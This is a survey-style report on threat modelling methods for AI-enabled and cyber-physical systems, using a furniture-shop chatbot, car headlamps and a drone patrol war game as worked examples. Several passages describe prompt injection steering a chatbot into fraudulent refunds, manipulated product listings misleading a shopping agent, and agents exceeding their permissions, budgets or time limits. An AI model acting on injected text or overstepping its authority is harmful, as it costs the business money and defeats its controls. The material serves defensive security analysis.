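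The knowledge base's 96 threats included all those the experts had found, which made the test easier because participants only had to recognise the relevant ones. Anyone who kept every suggestion would have missed none of the experts' threats. The researchers don't report how many irrelevant threats participants kept, and nobody did the task without the tool for comparison. The test suggests that beginners can use ThreatFinderAI to make a first list, which is useful for a company with no security staff, but an expert would still need to cut the list down.

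### Ordinary attacks and the choice of symbols

Attackers often need to break into a system by ordinary means before they can attack its model. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, put both kinds of attack on one diagram. Their example is a healthcare system that collects blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They chose standard STRIDE because they consider FMEA complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering.

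They found 18 threats to the AI parts of the system, eight specific to AI and ten conventional. Some of the conventional attacks help an attacker carry out the AI-specific ones. An attacker who eavesdrops on the link to the model gets patients' data and examples of the model's inputs and answers. The attacker can use the examples to build a copy of the model and then design inputs that make the real one give wrong answers. If the network team deals only with eavesdropping and the data scientists only with misleading inputs, neither may notice that encrypting the link would help against both.

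The results also depend on how the team draws the AI model in the diagram. In STRIDE, each kind of symbol has its own list of possible threats, and the list for an outside party includes only spoofing and repudiation. Some earlier researchers had drawn the model as an outside party, so the list they worked from left out tampering and information disclosure. Jaal and Bahsi draw the place where the hospital keeps its models as a data store. The list for a data store includes tampering, which led them to find that an attacker could replace a model with a malicious one.

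The furniture shop's diagram has the same flaw, because it shows the model provider as an outside party. STRIDE would not prompt anyone to ask what happens if the provider's model changes or the provider leaks the shop's data. The shop can correct this by drawing the rented model as a separate process on the far side of the trust boundary.

Four experts from the researchers' professional networks reviewed the healthcare analysis and agreed that its threats were relevant, but two of them noted that it barely covered insiders. The trust boundaries may be part of the reason, since the method skips any data flow that stays inside one. Jaal and Bahsi put model training and model tuning inside the same boundary, assuming that the organisation's procedures would protect the link between them, but a disgruntled employee could work on either side of that link.

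The study does not rank the threats, choose safeguards or include a full privacy analysis. Desmet and Joosen (2026) developed a separate privacy framework for generative AI because analysts using security methods often overlook privacy problems.

### A trial on a small firm's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted to know how well methods of this kind work at a small company. Their literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers. They kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts. They chose ThreatFinderAI and two others from the eight. They did not choose STRIDE-AI, which was also among the eight, because it was made for traditional machine learning and they wanted methods for generative AI.

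The first of these is ADMIn (attacks on dataset, model and input), by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024). They argue that listing assets suits developers and vendors, but may not be the best approach for organisations that only use AI. Their method starts from attacks instead. A team using it takes a standard diagram of AI software development, removes steps that don't apply, adds missing ones, and checks each step against a list of attacks. The team can then relate the attacks to STRIDE, but this step is optional. The researchers tried the method with the developers of two products, an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos and a program that detects potholes. Theft of the training data was a threat to the pothole program but not to the app, whose data was already public. Neither team felt it needed the STRIDE step.

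Researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson developed the other method for AI services that future 6G networks might offer. Their paper, *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), divides assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and safeguards for each group.

The firm's system reads customers' emails, including PDF attachments, and produces market reports for them. It has ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, and three of its components use language models. The researchers applied each method themselves, focusing on four AI-assisted processes and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP list for language-model applications. One of the list's ten entries, on the stores from which models fetch documents, did not apply to the firm.

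| OWASP category | AI-as-a-service method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
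| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Categories covered** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

A company that ran all three methods would still cover only four categories, because all three missed the same five. Two of the five, excessive agency and supply chain risks, are now near the top of OWASP's list.

The gaps come from what analysts draw and what they ask about the diagram. The firm rents its language models from Microsoft's cloud service, but none of the methods has symbols for AI supply chain elements such as third-party software libraries, so the diagram doesn't prompt analysts to consider faulty components from suppliers. Improper output handling, excessive agency and misinformation cause harm when other software or a person acts on the model's output, but analysts using the three methods mostly look for attacks on the model and its data.

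The scores can overstate or understate a method's coverage. A method got credit for a category if it found any threat of that type, however many others it missed, but the researchers gave no credit for unclear matches. For example, the AI-as-a-service method includes evasion, which a more generous marker might have counted as prompt injection because both work through the model's input.

Until the methods improve, a team can add five questions of its own to whichever one it uses:

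- Who supplies the model and the software around it, and how would we find out if they changed something?
- Which program or person acts on the model's output without checking it?
- What can the model do that its job does not require?
- What would an attacker gain from reading the model's standing instructions?
- Where would a confident wrong answer cost us money or hurt someone?

### What seven practitioners thought

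Seven members of the firm's development team read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. The survey covered whether the method found important threats, threats specific to generative AI, and threats the team would have missed. It also covered whether the method addressed problems in how people and the system interact, gave clear safeguards, took reasonable effort, and fitted the team's way of working.

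ThreatFinderAI had the highest average score on all seven. The AI-as-a-service method beat ADMIn on several, including the importance of the threats and the clarity of the safeguards, even though it had missed prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that attacks on the model, one of ADMIn's three groups of attacks, had little relevance to a firm that develops no models. This undercuts the argument that a method based on attacks is better for organisations that only use AI, because ADMIn starts from attacks but its diagram still describes a developer's work. All three methods scored lowest on problems between people and the system.

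The team most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks of sensitive data, and one member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt the methods, team members said they would need templates and checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a link to their ticketing system.

The team's requests for templates and tickets are probably more reliable than the ratings, because they came from people who knew their own daily work. They also fit the earlier finding that agile teams abandon threat modelling when it takes too long. None of the raters had used any of the methods, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report they read included the coverage results, which may have influenced their scores for finding AI threats. The study also covered only one system at one firm, and all seven raters worked there. A company that builds its own models might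 have found ADMIn more useful than they did.

Automation could reduce the effort, but it isn't yet a safe substitute for an analyst. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight language models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Stronger models have come out since, so a company could run its own test by comparing a model's list of threats with one its staff drew up separately.

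### When the system acts on its own

Excessive agency is the most important gap for AI agents, and researchers disagree about how to close it. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) propose adding a seventh letter to STRIDE, an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and interference with an agent's reasoning. They also trained models to find these threats in diagrams. Software generated the roughly 1,200 examples they used for training and testing, so good results on these would be little evidence of how well the models would work on a real company's diagrams.

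The alternative is to keep STRIDE's six threat types and reinterpret them. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), elevation of privilege includes an agent that uses a permission nobody gave it, exceeds its budget or keeps running past its time limit. This addresses a gap in STRIDE-AI, where authorisation concerns only who may use the model. Every customer is allowed to email the furniture shop's chatbot, so a fraudulent refund involves no breach of authorisation by STRIDE-AI's definition. Under the newer definition, the shop also has to decide what the chatbot itself may do, and it can enforce those limits in the refund service. Reinterpreting the type is more useful than adding a letter, because the A mostly covers attacks that the catalogues already list.

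Some researchers think STRIDE needs replacing for agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE treats a system's structure as fixed and so misses behaviour that emerges as agents adapt. The paper uses MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent's design into seven layers and looks for threats within and between them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) keeps an asset-based approach and works out how ordinary and AI-specific weaknesses could affect the important assets of agents that write and run code.

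*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison of STRIDE and MAESTRO, using a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. The MAESTRO analysis found 48 threats, and a structured STRIDE analysis fully or partly found 32 of them. That is a respectable result for a method from 1999, especially since STRIDE was scored against the threats MAESTRO had found. But the STRIDE analysis used STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model write the threats, so the result doesn't show what a human team would have found.

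The protocol shows why STRIDE is difficult to apply to agents. Each purchase needs a digitally signed approval, which nobody can forge or alter. But an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs, such as product listings. The agent then prepares an order that the customer would not have wanted, and the signature on it is valid. If the misleading text is in a merchant's own listing, the merchant was allowed to edit it, so an analyst looking for spoofing or tampering might find nothing wrong.

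An AI system can cause harm without an attacker. To close complaints faster, the shop's chatbot might pay £45 each to forty customers whose orders arrived in perfect condition. Nobody has broken in, and the chatbot has not exceeded its authority, because every payment is below the £50 limit. Adding a seventh letter to STRIDE for attacks would not help. The FMEA part of STRIDE-AI would do better, because it includes the question of what an asset must not do. The shop would answer that the chatbot must not refund an order that arrived safely, and would then look for ways that could happen.

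Even FMEA can miss some losses, because it examines how individual assets fail, and a loss can occur when none of them does. Suppose the warehouse logs a return as soon as a customer books one, and the refund service pays whenever it finds a logged return. Both work as designed, but the shop refunds customers who never send their sofas back. To find this problem, the team has to ask when a refund is safe to pay, which requires looking at the warehouse and the refund service together.

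## How threat modelling was adapted for cyber-physical systems

Engineers of cars, power grids and chemical plants dealt with losses like the furniture shop's faulty returns long before AI agents existed. They build cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Security specialists first analysed these systems with methods designed for office computing, but those methods missed important dangers, so the specialists changed them. Several of the changes are useful for AI, especially for agents that act without asking for approval.

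### Why methods for office computing fell short

Most threat modelling methods focus on protecting data. That suits an office, where the typical loss is a stolen customer list, but an attack on a factory can kill people. For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed eleven security experts who work on vehicles, industrial plants and similar systems. One said an attack could "cause an explosion within a plant".

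Secrecy also matters less. Six of the experts raised data integrity and six raised availability, but only one raised confidentiality. One expert explained that in a control system "the data is the control message". Altering or blocking a command to a car's brakes can cause a crash, while reading it reveals very little.

An attacker may want to make equipment behave in ways its designers never intended, and a team that looked only for data leaks would miss this kind of attack. Two pieces of malware that Jamil and colleagues mention had this purpose. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and Triton targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Pickford, Attale and colleagues write in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* that attacks on car sensors often have a similar aim. Researchers have fooled a radar about both the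 distance and the speed of an object, which could trigger a car's emergency brake or stop it from working.

The machines also stay in service for a long time, often decades. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) explains that operators seldom update the software because a change could make the equipment less reliable or even unsafe. Known weaknesses therefore accumulate. Many operators rely on an "air gap", meaning that no network connects the machinery to the outside world.

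Huang and colleagues describe a six-month intrusion that crossed such a gap, adapted from one team member's professional experience. The attackers broke into an organisation's office network and took over the computer of an engineer who had access to the isolated plant. The engineer unknowingly carried malware into the plant on a USB stick, and the stick later carried information about the plant back out. The attackers used this information to write a second piece of malware, which suppressed alarms in the fifth month and disrupted the plant's operations in the sixth.

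### Following a threat through to the machinery

In 2017, Khan and three colleagues published an adaptation of STRIDE for cyber-physical systems. According to Jamil and colleagues' summary, Khan's team focused on the data flowing between components, looked for weaknesses in the computing parts, and identified how each weakness could affect the physical parts.

For a water tank with a level sensor, a controller and an inlet valve, a team using ordinary STRIDE would note that someone could tamper with the sensor's readings. With the extra step, the team also works out that a false low reading would make the controller keep the valve open until the tank overflowed. The team then knows how serious the tampering is and can consider a safeguard that doesn't depend on the network, such as a float that closes the valve mechanically.

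But analysts who examine a system one component at a time can still miss dangers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes an application of STRIDE to a testbed with synchrophasors, which measure a power grid at several places at exactly the same time. STRIDE was quick and effective for individual components, but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them. Suppose the water tank also has an outlet valve. Opening the inlet alone is harmless, and so is closing the outlet alone, but an intruder or a tired operator who does both will flood the building. STPA, the subject of the next section, is better suited to finding such combinations.

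Most later work has applied STRIDE to industrial systems with little change, according to a review summarised in *OT security architectures and threat modeling for industrial control systems*. One exception is *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a case study of a small local power network. It bases its search for threats on a classification of attacks. Another is *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, in which Elleman, Christian and Hale extend STRIDE to physical threats and use a language model to reduce the amount of expert work.

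### Whether the driver can still prevent the crash

EVITA, a European research project on the security of computers in cars, began in 2008. Its members borrowed the concept of controllability from safety engineering. Controllability is the driver's ability to avoid an accident once something has gone wrong, and EVITA's scale for it runs from 1, where a normal human response is usually enough, to 4, where nothing the driver does can help.

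Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, combine controllability, $C$, with two other ratings. The severity of injuries, $S$, runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 4 for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. The probability that an attack succeeds, $P$, runs from 1 to 5. They present the resulting safety risk, $R$, as a table, but a simple sum reproduces every entry:

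$$R = S + P + C - 4$$

Negative results count as 0, and anything above 7 becomes "7+", which is unlikely to be acceptable. The same attack can rate up to three levels higher if the driver has no chance to react.

One example is a car that brakes automatically when another vehicle warns of an emergency. An attacker could forward a genuine warning from somewhere else and fake the car's satellite position, so that the danger appears to be just ahead. Forwarding the warning has a $P$ of 5 and faking the position has a $P$ of 4. The attacker has to do both, so the combined attack gets the lower value, 4. With $S$ and $C$ both at 2, the safety risk is 4.

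*Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009), the project's full report, gives this attack the same probability but a risk of 7, with severity rated at 4 and controllability at 3. Members of the project evidently disagreed about how many people would be hurt and how well drivers would cope. A gap of three levels could easily determine whether a carmaker pays for a safeguard.

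The ratings may be unreliable, but the question is still worth asking because it leads to other kinds of safeguard. A carmaker could limit how hard the car brakes in response to a radio message alone, or warn the driver a moment earlier. Either measure would make the attack less likely to hurt someone, without making it harder to carry out.

### Zones and conduits

Factories and power stations commonly use ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. A team divides the plant into zones, groups of assets with similar security needs, and identifies the conduits, or connections, between them. One expert whom Jamil and colleagues interviewed had used these standards to build a tool that identifies the physical and digital threats to each asset, zone and conduit.

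A water company, for example, might put the controllers that add chlorine in one zone, the operators' screens in another and the office computers in a third. If the controllers are too old to run modern security software, the company can instead protect the conduits between zones, for instance by letting readings out to the office computers but blocking commands from them.

This works only if the team finds all the conduits. In Huang and colleagues' example, the engineer's USB stick was a conduit between the office and the plant, but a network diagram would not have shown it. A team should therefore ask which people and portable devices move between zones, as well as which cables connect them.

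### One attack on a car's headlamps

ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles published in August 2021, describes a process called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Carmakers have a strong reason to do one because UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment of the vehicle a condition for official approval of a new model (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) criticises the standard for covering what to do but not how.

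*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard's headlamp example as a case study. A small computer called the body control unit sends a "lamp request" over the car's internal network to the switch that powers the headlamps. A gateway connects this network to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth. The system and the accident below come from the example, but the ratings are illustrative.

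1. **Asset and damage.** The asset is the lamp request, which needs integrity. If someone falsifies it, the headlamps could go out at night and the car could hit a tree.
2. **Impact.** The team rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Here the safety impact is severe and the privacy impact negligible.
3. **Threat scenario.** A false signal turns the headlamps off.
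4. **Attack path.** The attacker takes over the navigation unit through Bluetooth and makes it send a false lamp request. The gateway passes the request on, and the switch cuts the power.
5. **Attack feasibility.** The team gives points for the effort the attacker needs, in five categories.
6. **Risk value.** The team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** The team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

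The fifth step takes the most judgement. The standard's example values rate a total of 0 to 13 points as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The table rates the same attack twice, once for the person who invents it and once for someone who follows published instructions.

| Effort needed (illustrative) | Inventor of the attack | Follower |
|---|---|---|
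| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **7** |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 4 | 5 |

The risk values come from the standard's sample matrix. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reports that severe impact gives a risk of 5 with high feasibility and 3 with low feasibility, so medium feasibility gives 4.

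To treat the risk, the carmaker could avoid it by removing the link between the navigation unit and the headlamps, share it with a supplier through a contract, or retain it and record why. The carmaker could also reduce the risk by setting the gateway to discard lamp requests from the navigation unit, so that the attacker would have to break into the gateway as well. If that took six months, the inventor's points for time would rise from 4 to 17 and the total to 30, which would make feasibility very low and the risk value 2.

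The team would still have to examine other paths, because the car's diagnostic socket also leads to the gateway. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of assigning the threat the rating of the easiest path.

### How much the scores can tell

Breier and Hou show that the scores can be badly misleading for attacks on hardware. The standard offers three sample methods for rating feasibility, and two of them give every attack that needs physical access a very low rating, whatever the component's design. Extracting a secret key shared by a whole fleet through an unlocked test port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a thoroughly evaluated security chip.

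The points method has the opposite problem. Breier and Hou use it to rate an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a chip while the chip is checking new software. The rating can be high, medium, low or very low, depending on who carries out the attack and whether the technique is already published. An owner, who has unlimited time with their own car, gets 0 points for opportunity, while a stranger who would have to remove a part and put it back unnoticed gets 10. If the impact is major, the risk value for this attack ranges from 1 to 4.

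Their remedy is to assume that a component does not resist an attack until there is evidence that it does. They also argue that a simple attack can make a sophisticated one irrelevant. Seven of the ten published attacks they examined used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. Ten published studies are a small sample and weak evidence of what criminals do, but the pattern fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that phishers prefer simple tricks.

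The points for time also rise steeply, from 4 for a month's work to 17 for six months'. If an AI tool shortened a six-month job to one month, an attack with 24 points would drop to 11 and go straight from low feasibility to high, even though the car itself had not changed. A carmaker therefore has to revisit its ratings, even for cars it designed years ago.

Marques and colleagues try to make ratings more systematic by taking them from CAPEC, a MITRE catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They derive feasibility from its entries for likelihood and skill, and impact from those for severity. This saves work, but a pattern has the same listed severity whether the attacker uses it to turn off the headlamps or the radio, so the team doing the analysis still needs to judge the impact from its own knowledge of the car.

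### Starting from the worst outcome

Consequence-driven engineering avoids much of the argument about feasibility by starting with a few outcomes that the organisation could not tolerate, however unlikely they seem. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the best-known version for power grids and other critical infrastructure. After choosing the outcomes, engineers work out which equipment could cause each one and how, and what an attacker would need to know and reach. They then change the design so that the outcome is impossible, or at least no longer depends on software.

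A carmaker might wire the headlamps' power switch to keep the lamps on at night unless the driver's own control is off. A false lamp request would then have no effect, whether it came through Bluetooth, the diagnostic socket or an undiscovered route.

The approach needs engineers who understand the physical process very well, and it leaves smaller losses to other methods. Huang and colleagues recommend it for cyber-physical systems but do not test it. They add that these systems often deteriorate gradually before they fail, so operators may be able to step in after an attack has begun if someone has planned how.

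### How experts work in practice

Six of the eleven experts in Jamil and colleagues' study used STRIDE, which surprised the researchers because it was made for office systems. Two used EVITA or a variant of it. Attack trees, DREAD and two other methods had one user each. Most experts combined several methods or standards because each gave a different view of the system, although this took more time.

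The experts' training influenced what they looked for. Those with a background in control systems asked how an attacker could make the physical parts malfunction, while those from information technology mostly looked for threats to data. Three of the experts used Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which does not cover physical components.

Experience in one industry did not transfer well to another. Some of the experts had worked on mining, transport and power grids, and found unfamiliar equipment each time. Several wanted a shared library of common threats and safeguards. Such a library would help newcomers but have the same limits as any other catalogue.

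Eight of the eleven experts had some way of updating a threat model when the system changed, though some admitted that they did it only to get a product to the next stage of development. One expert thought that carmakers could not update their threat models properly because they did not know about all the threats in their suppliers' parts. Companies that rent AI models have much the same difficulty.

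One participant said that the quality of a threat model depends on "the expert, nothing else". A few organisations had colleagues review each other's work, held reviews at project milestones or checked the model against a list of requirements. Managers sometimes asked more than one expert for a threat model, especially after an attack. The teams in Tuma's experiments agreed so little that it would make more sense to get a second opinion before an attack.

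These are experts' own accounts of what they do. The researchers originally asked some of them to analyse a real system and planned to study the resulting threat models, but the volunteers did not have time.

Huang and colleagues' review suggests that research had not solved these problems by 2024. They found 366 articles (the abstract gives 428) and kept 15. Seven of the 15 were mainly about threat modelling methods, and four of these used STRIDE. Only one of the seven addressed how a threat model should change as attackers adopt new techniques, a serious omission for equipment that lasts decades. Huang and colleagues also point out that it is sometimes impossible to draw an accurate data flow diagram of a cyber-physical system.

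However, Huang and colleagues searched titles for terms such as "threat model" and left out work from safety and control engineering. The literature may therefore depend less on methods from office IT than their 15 papers suggest.

### What carries over to AI

Tracing a threat to its physical result is easy to adapt to AI agents. The trace ends instead at an action such as a payment or a deleted file, as it did when the furniture shop traced a fraudster's email to a refund.

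The idea of controllability is useful too. If the refund service holds payments until the next morning instead of paying at once, staff can check the list and cancel any that look wrong, even though the chatbot is just as easy to fool. EVITA's scale for rating controllability is harder to reuse. Safety engineers have long experience of how drivers react in an emergency, but there is no comparable experience with people who supervise an agent sending hundreds of messages a minute. Fully automated cars already raise this problem, because there may be no driver to take over.

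Zones work for AI if the conduits between them carry only a few fixed types of data. The shop could put the chatbot in one zone and the refund service in another, and let only an order number and an amount pass between them. If the conduit carried free text to a second language model, it could also carry an attacker's instructions.

Consequence-driven engineering suits an AI system when the harm has to pass through a simple component, such as a valve or a payment service. If the system issues refunds for a shop, for example, the payment service can cap the daily total. It is much harder to find an equivalent for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because the words themselves cause the harm and reach the reader directly.

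The feasibility scores need the most caution when applied to AI. Breier and Hou give no points for opportunity when an attacker can buy a spare part and study it in a laboratory, and this rule applies directly to anyone who downloads a model with published parameters. But the ratings assume a fixed design. A valve responds the same way each time it receives a command, and an engineer can calculate the pressure at which a tank will burst. A chatbot, however, may refuse instructions in an attacker's email and then follow a reworded version, and the provider may replace the model next month.

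Breier and Hou's rule about evidence therefore matters even more for AI than for cars. The shop should lower its rating for prompt injection only when its own tests show that the provider's new model is more resistant, not because the provider advertises it as such.

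## Using STPA to find attacks on systems that contain AI

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding losses like the furniture shop's unreturned sofas, where every part works as designed and the shop still loses money. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT, who treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the crash of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above Mars.

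Engineers testing the legs, sensors and engines separately would have found nothing broken. A team using STPA looks instead at which commands could cause an accident, and what information the person or program issuing those commands relies on.

### The four steps

1. **Losses and hazards.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the states of the whole system that would lead to them under the worst conditions. One of the shop's losses is money, and one of its hazards is refunding goods that the customer keeps. Reversing the hazard gives a rule: the shop must not refund goods that the customer keeps. Leveson and Thomas advise having at most seven to ten hazards, none of which names a component. "The chatbot misreads an email" is only one possible cause, and starting there would make it easy to overlook the others.
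2. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. Each controller has rules for deciding what to do and a picture of the process it controls, which may be wrong.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team goes through every command and works out when it would cause a hazard.
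4. **Loss scenarios.** The team works backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes, such as bad rules or wrong feedback. It also looks for cases where the command is right but something goes wrong afterwards, for instance when the refund service pays the same refund twice.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The aircraft examples in this table come from the handbook.

| How the command is unsafe | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | The shop's chatbot |
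|---|---|---|
| It is missing | No braking after landing | No refund for a parcel that the courier lost |
| It is wrong for the situation | Braking during a normal takeoff | A refund for an order that arrived safely |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too late after touchdown | A refund before the returned sofa reaches the warehouse |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Does not apply, because a refund is a single payment |

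The third row covers the sofa problem. In the fourth step, the team would trace it to the warehouse's log, which records a return as soon as the customer books one. The shop can then log bookings and arrivals separately and refund customers only after their items arrive. A team thinking only about fraud would probably also miss the first row, because a thief gains nothing when the shop keeps its money.

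Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". Every unsafe command fits one of them, but a team can still fail to think of a situation in which a command is unsafe.

### Adding an attacker

STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA. The second and third steps stay the same, but in the fourth, the team considers how an attacker could forge, alter, block or read each command and piece of feedback. On a wet runway, for example, an aircraft's wheels may slide without turning, so the brake computer calculates that the aircraft is still in the air and does not brake. An attacker who forges the wheel-speed signal can produce the same result. Comparing wheel speed with an independent measurement could help in both cases.

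Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one safeguard may prevent both. But an attacker can arrange rare combinations of events, which makes them much more likely. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst conditions, and to keep an unsafe command on the list even if an existing safeguard should catch it. This is sensible when somebody is trying to create those conditions, though it can seem excessive for accidents.

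The extra question about attackers resembles STRIDE, and a team that knows STRIDE could use that method here. The main difference is that the STPA team already knows which loss a forged signal would cause, so it is less likely to list threats that would not cause a loss.

### When a model gives the orders

In the furniture shop's data flow diagram, the customer's email and the chatbot's refund command are both arrows. A control diagram distinguishes them by showing the refund command going down from the chatbot to the refund service, and the email as information for the chatbot to use. This makes it easy to see that in prompt injection, text that should only inform the chatbot acts as a command from higher in the diagram.

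Leveson and Thomas also stress that an arrow marked as a command does not mean that anyone will obey the command. They were thinking of pilots and air traffic controllers, but the warning applies equally to language models, which usually but not always follow their standing instructions.

STPA also draws attention to feedback, which software designers tend to neglect. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a Google program that reduces a service's allowance of computing resources when the service doesn't use all of it. Cutting the allowance below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated its cuts, but they understood less well how it got its figures on current use.

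In 2021 the program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service, and scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no engineer received a warning. The cut went ahead and caused a major outage. The overnight hold on the furniture shop's refunds would be just as useless if nobody received the list in the morning.

Control diagrams are also smaller than data flow diagrams. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control diagram for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, while the company's data flow diagrams can have more than 100. In one control diagram with four boxes, the team immediately noticed that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. But control diagrams leave out physical connections. One might not show the USB stick that carried malware into an isolated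 plant, so a security team may still need a data flow diagram to find how an attacker could get in.

### A missing alert on a drone patrol

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried STPA-Sec in a war game. In their scenario, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a base. One operator supervises the swarm by telling an AI agent what to achieve. The agent uses software tools to send missions to the drones' flight control system, which turns the missions into movements. A computer vision model searches the sensor data for people and objects, and the agent passes alerts to the operator.

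The defenders (Blue) used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attackers (Red) used a modified version because they did not know the full design. They chose the losses they wanted to cause, then listed the responsibilities any system of this kind would have, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and recognising what to report. All five responsibilities they listed existed in Blue's system, so defenders should not expect secrecy to hide a system's basic functions.

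One of the unsafe control actions was a missing alert, and the analysis runs from loss to safeguard like this:

- **Loss:** the system fails in its mission of defending the base.
- **Hazard:** the system does not detect hostile activity.
- **Unsafe control action:** a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.
- **Loss scenarios:** Red proposed three ways to make this happen, and the teams compared each with Blue's safeguards.

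| Red's proposal | Blue's safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly forces | Tags that a camera can read, to identify friendly forces | The attack fails |
| Use visual patterns that make the vision model miss people | Blue considered special training for the model and processing its input images | Needs practical testing |
| Create ambiguous signs that draw the drone off its route | None | The attack succeeds |

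Strictly speaking, an alert is feedback, because it goes up to the operator. Leveson and Thomas say such mix-ups rarely matter, because the team looks for missing feedback in the fourth step anyway.

The third attack is the most instructive because it works even if the vision model makes no mistakes. The drone is supposed to investigate anything ambiguous, and while it does so, nobody is watching its usual route. Testers who examined only the vision model would not find this problem.

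Blue had no safeguard, but the analysis suggests one. If every stretch of the perimeter must stay under watch, a drone should leave its route only after another has taken over. If none is free, the system should warn the operator that a stretch is uncovered. Blue could test this in a simulator by sending several drones to investigate at once and checking for gaps. The safeguard would also help when there is no attack and the ambiguous sign comes from a deer.

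### What the war game can show

Red proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant (95%), Blue had not anticipated 11 (52%), and 10 succeeded at least partly (48%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because one attack changes them by almost five points and the published list includes only 20 of the 21.

Both teams identified the same four losses, although Blue put loss of life first and Red put loss of sensitive information first. They also found most of the same hazards, but Blue missed that a drone could become uncontrollable. This omission is surprising because the team was using a method based on control.

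Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop safeguards. This is true in the weak sense that Blue anticipated 10 attacks, but the exercise had no comparison group. A team using STRIDE, a threat catalogue or no set method might have done as well. Both teams also used versions of the same method, which probably made their ideas more alike. Blue might have anticipated fewer attacks from people who didn't know STPA.

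The published slides give the number of attacks that Blue anticipated and the number that succeeded, but don't show how the two groups overlap. If the anticipated attacks were the ones that failed, the analysis probably led to useful safeguards. The outcomes also seem to be judgements made on paper, since the slides describe no flights and the visual patterns were judged to need practical testing.

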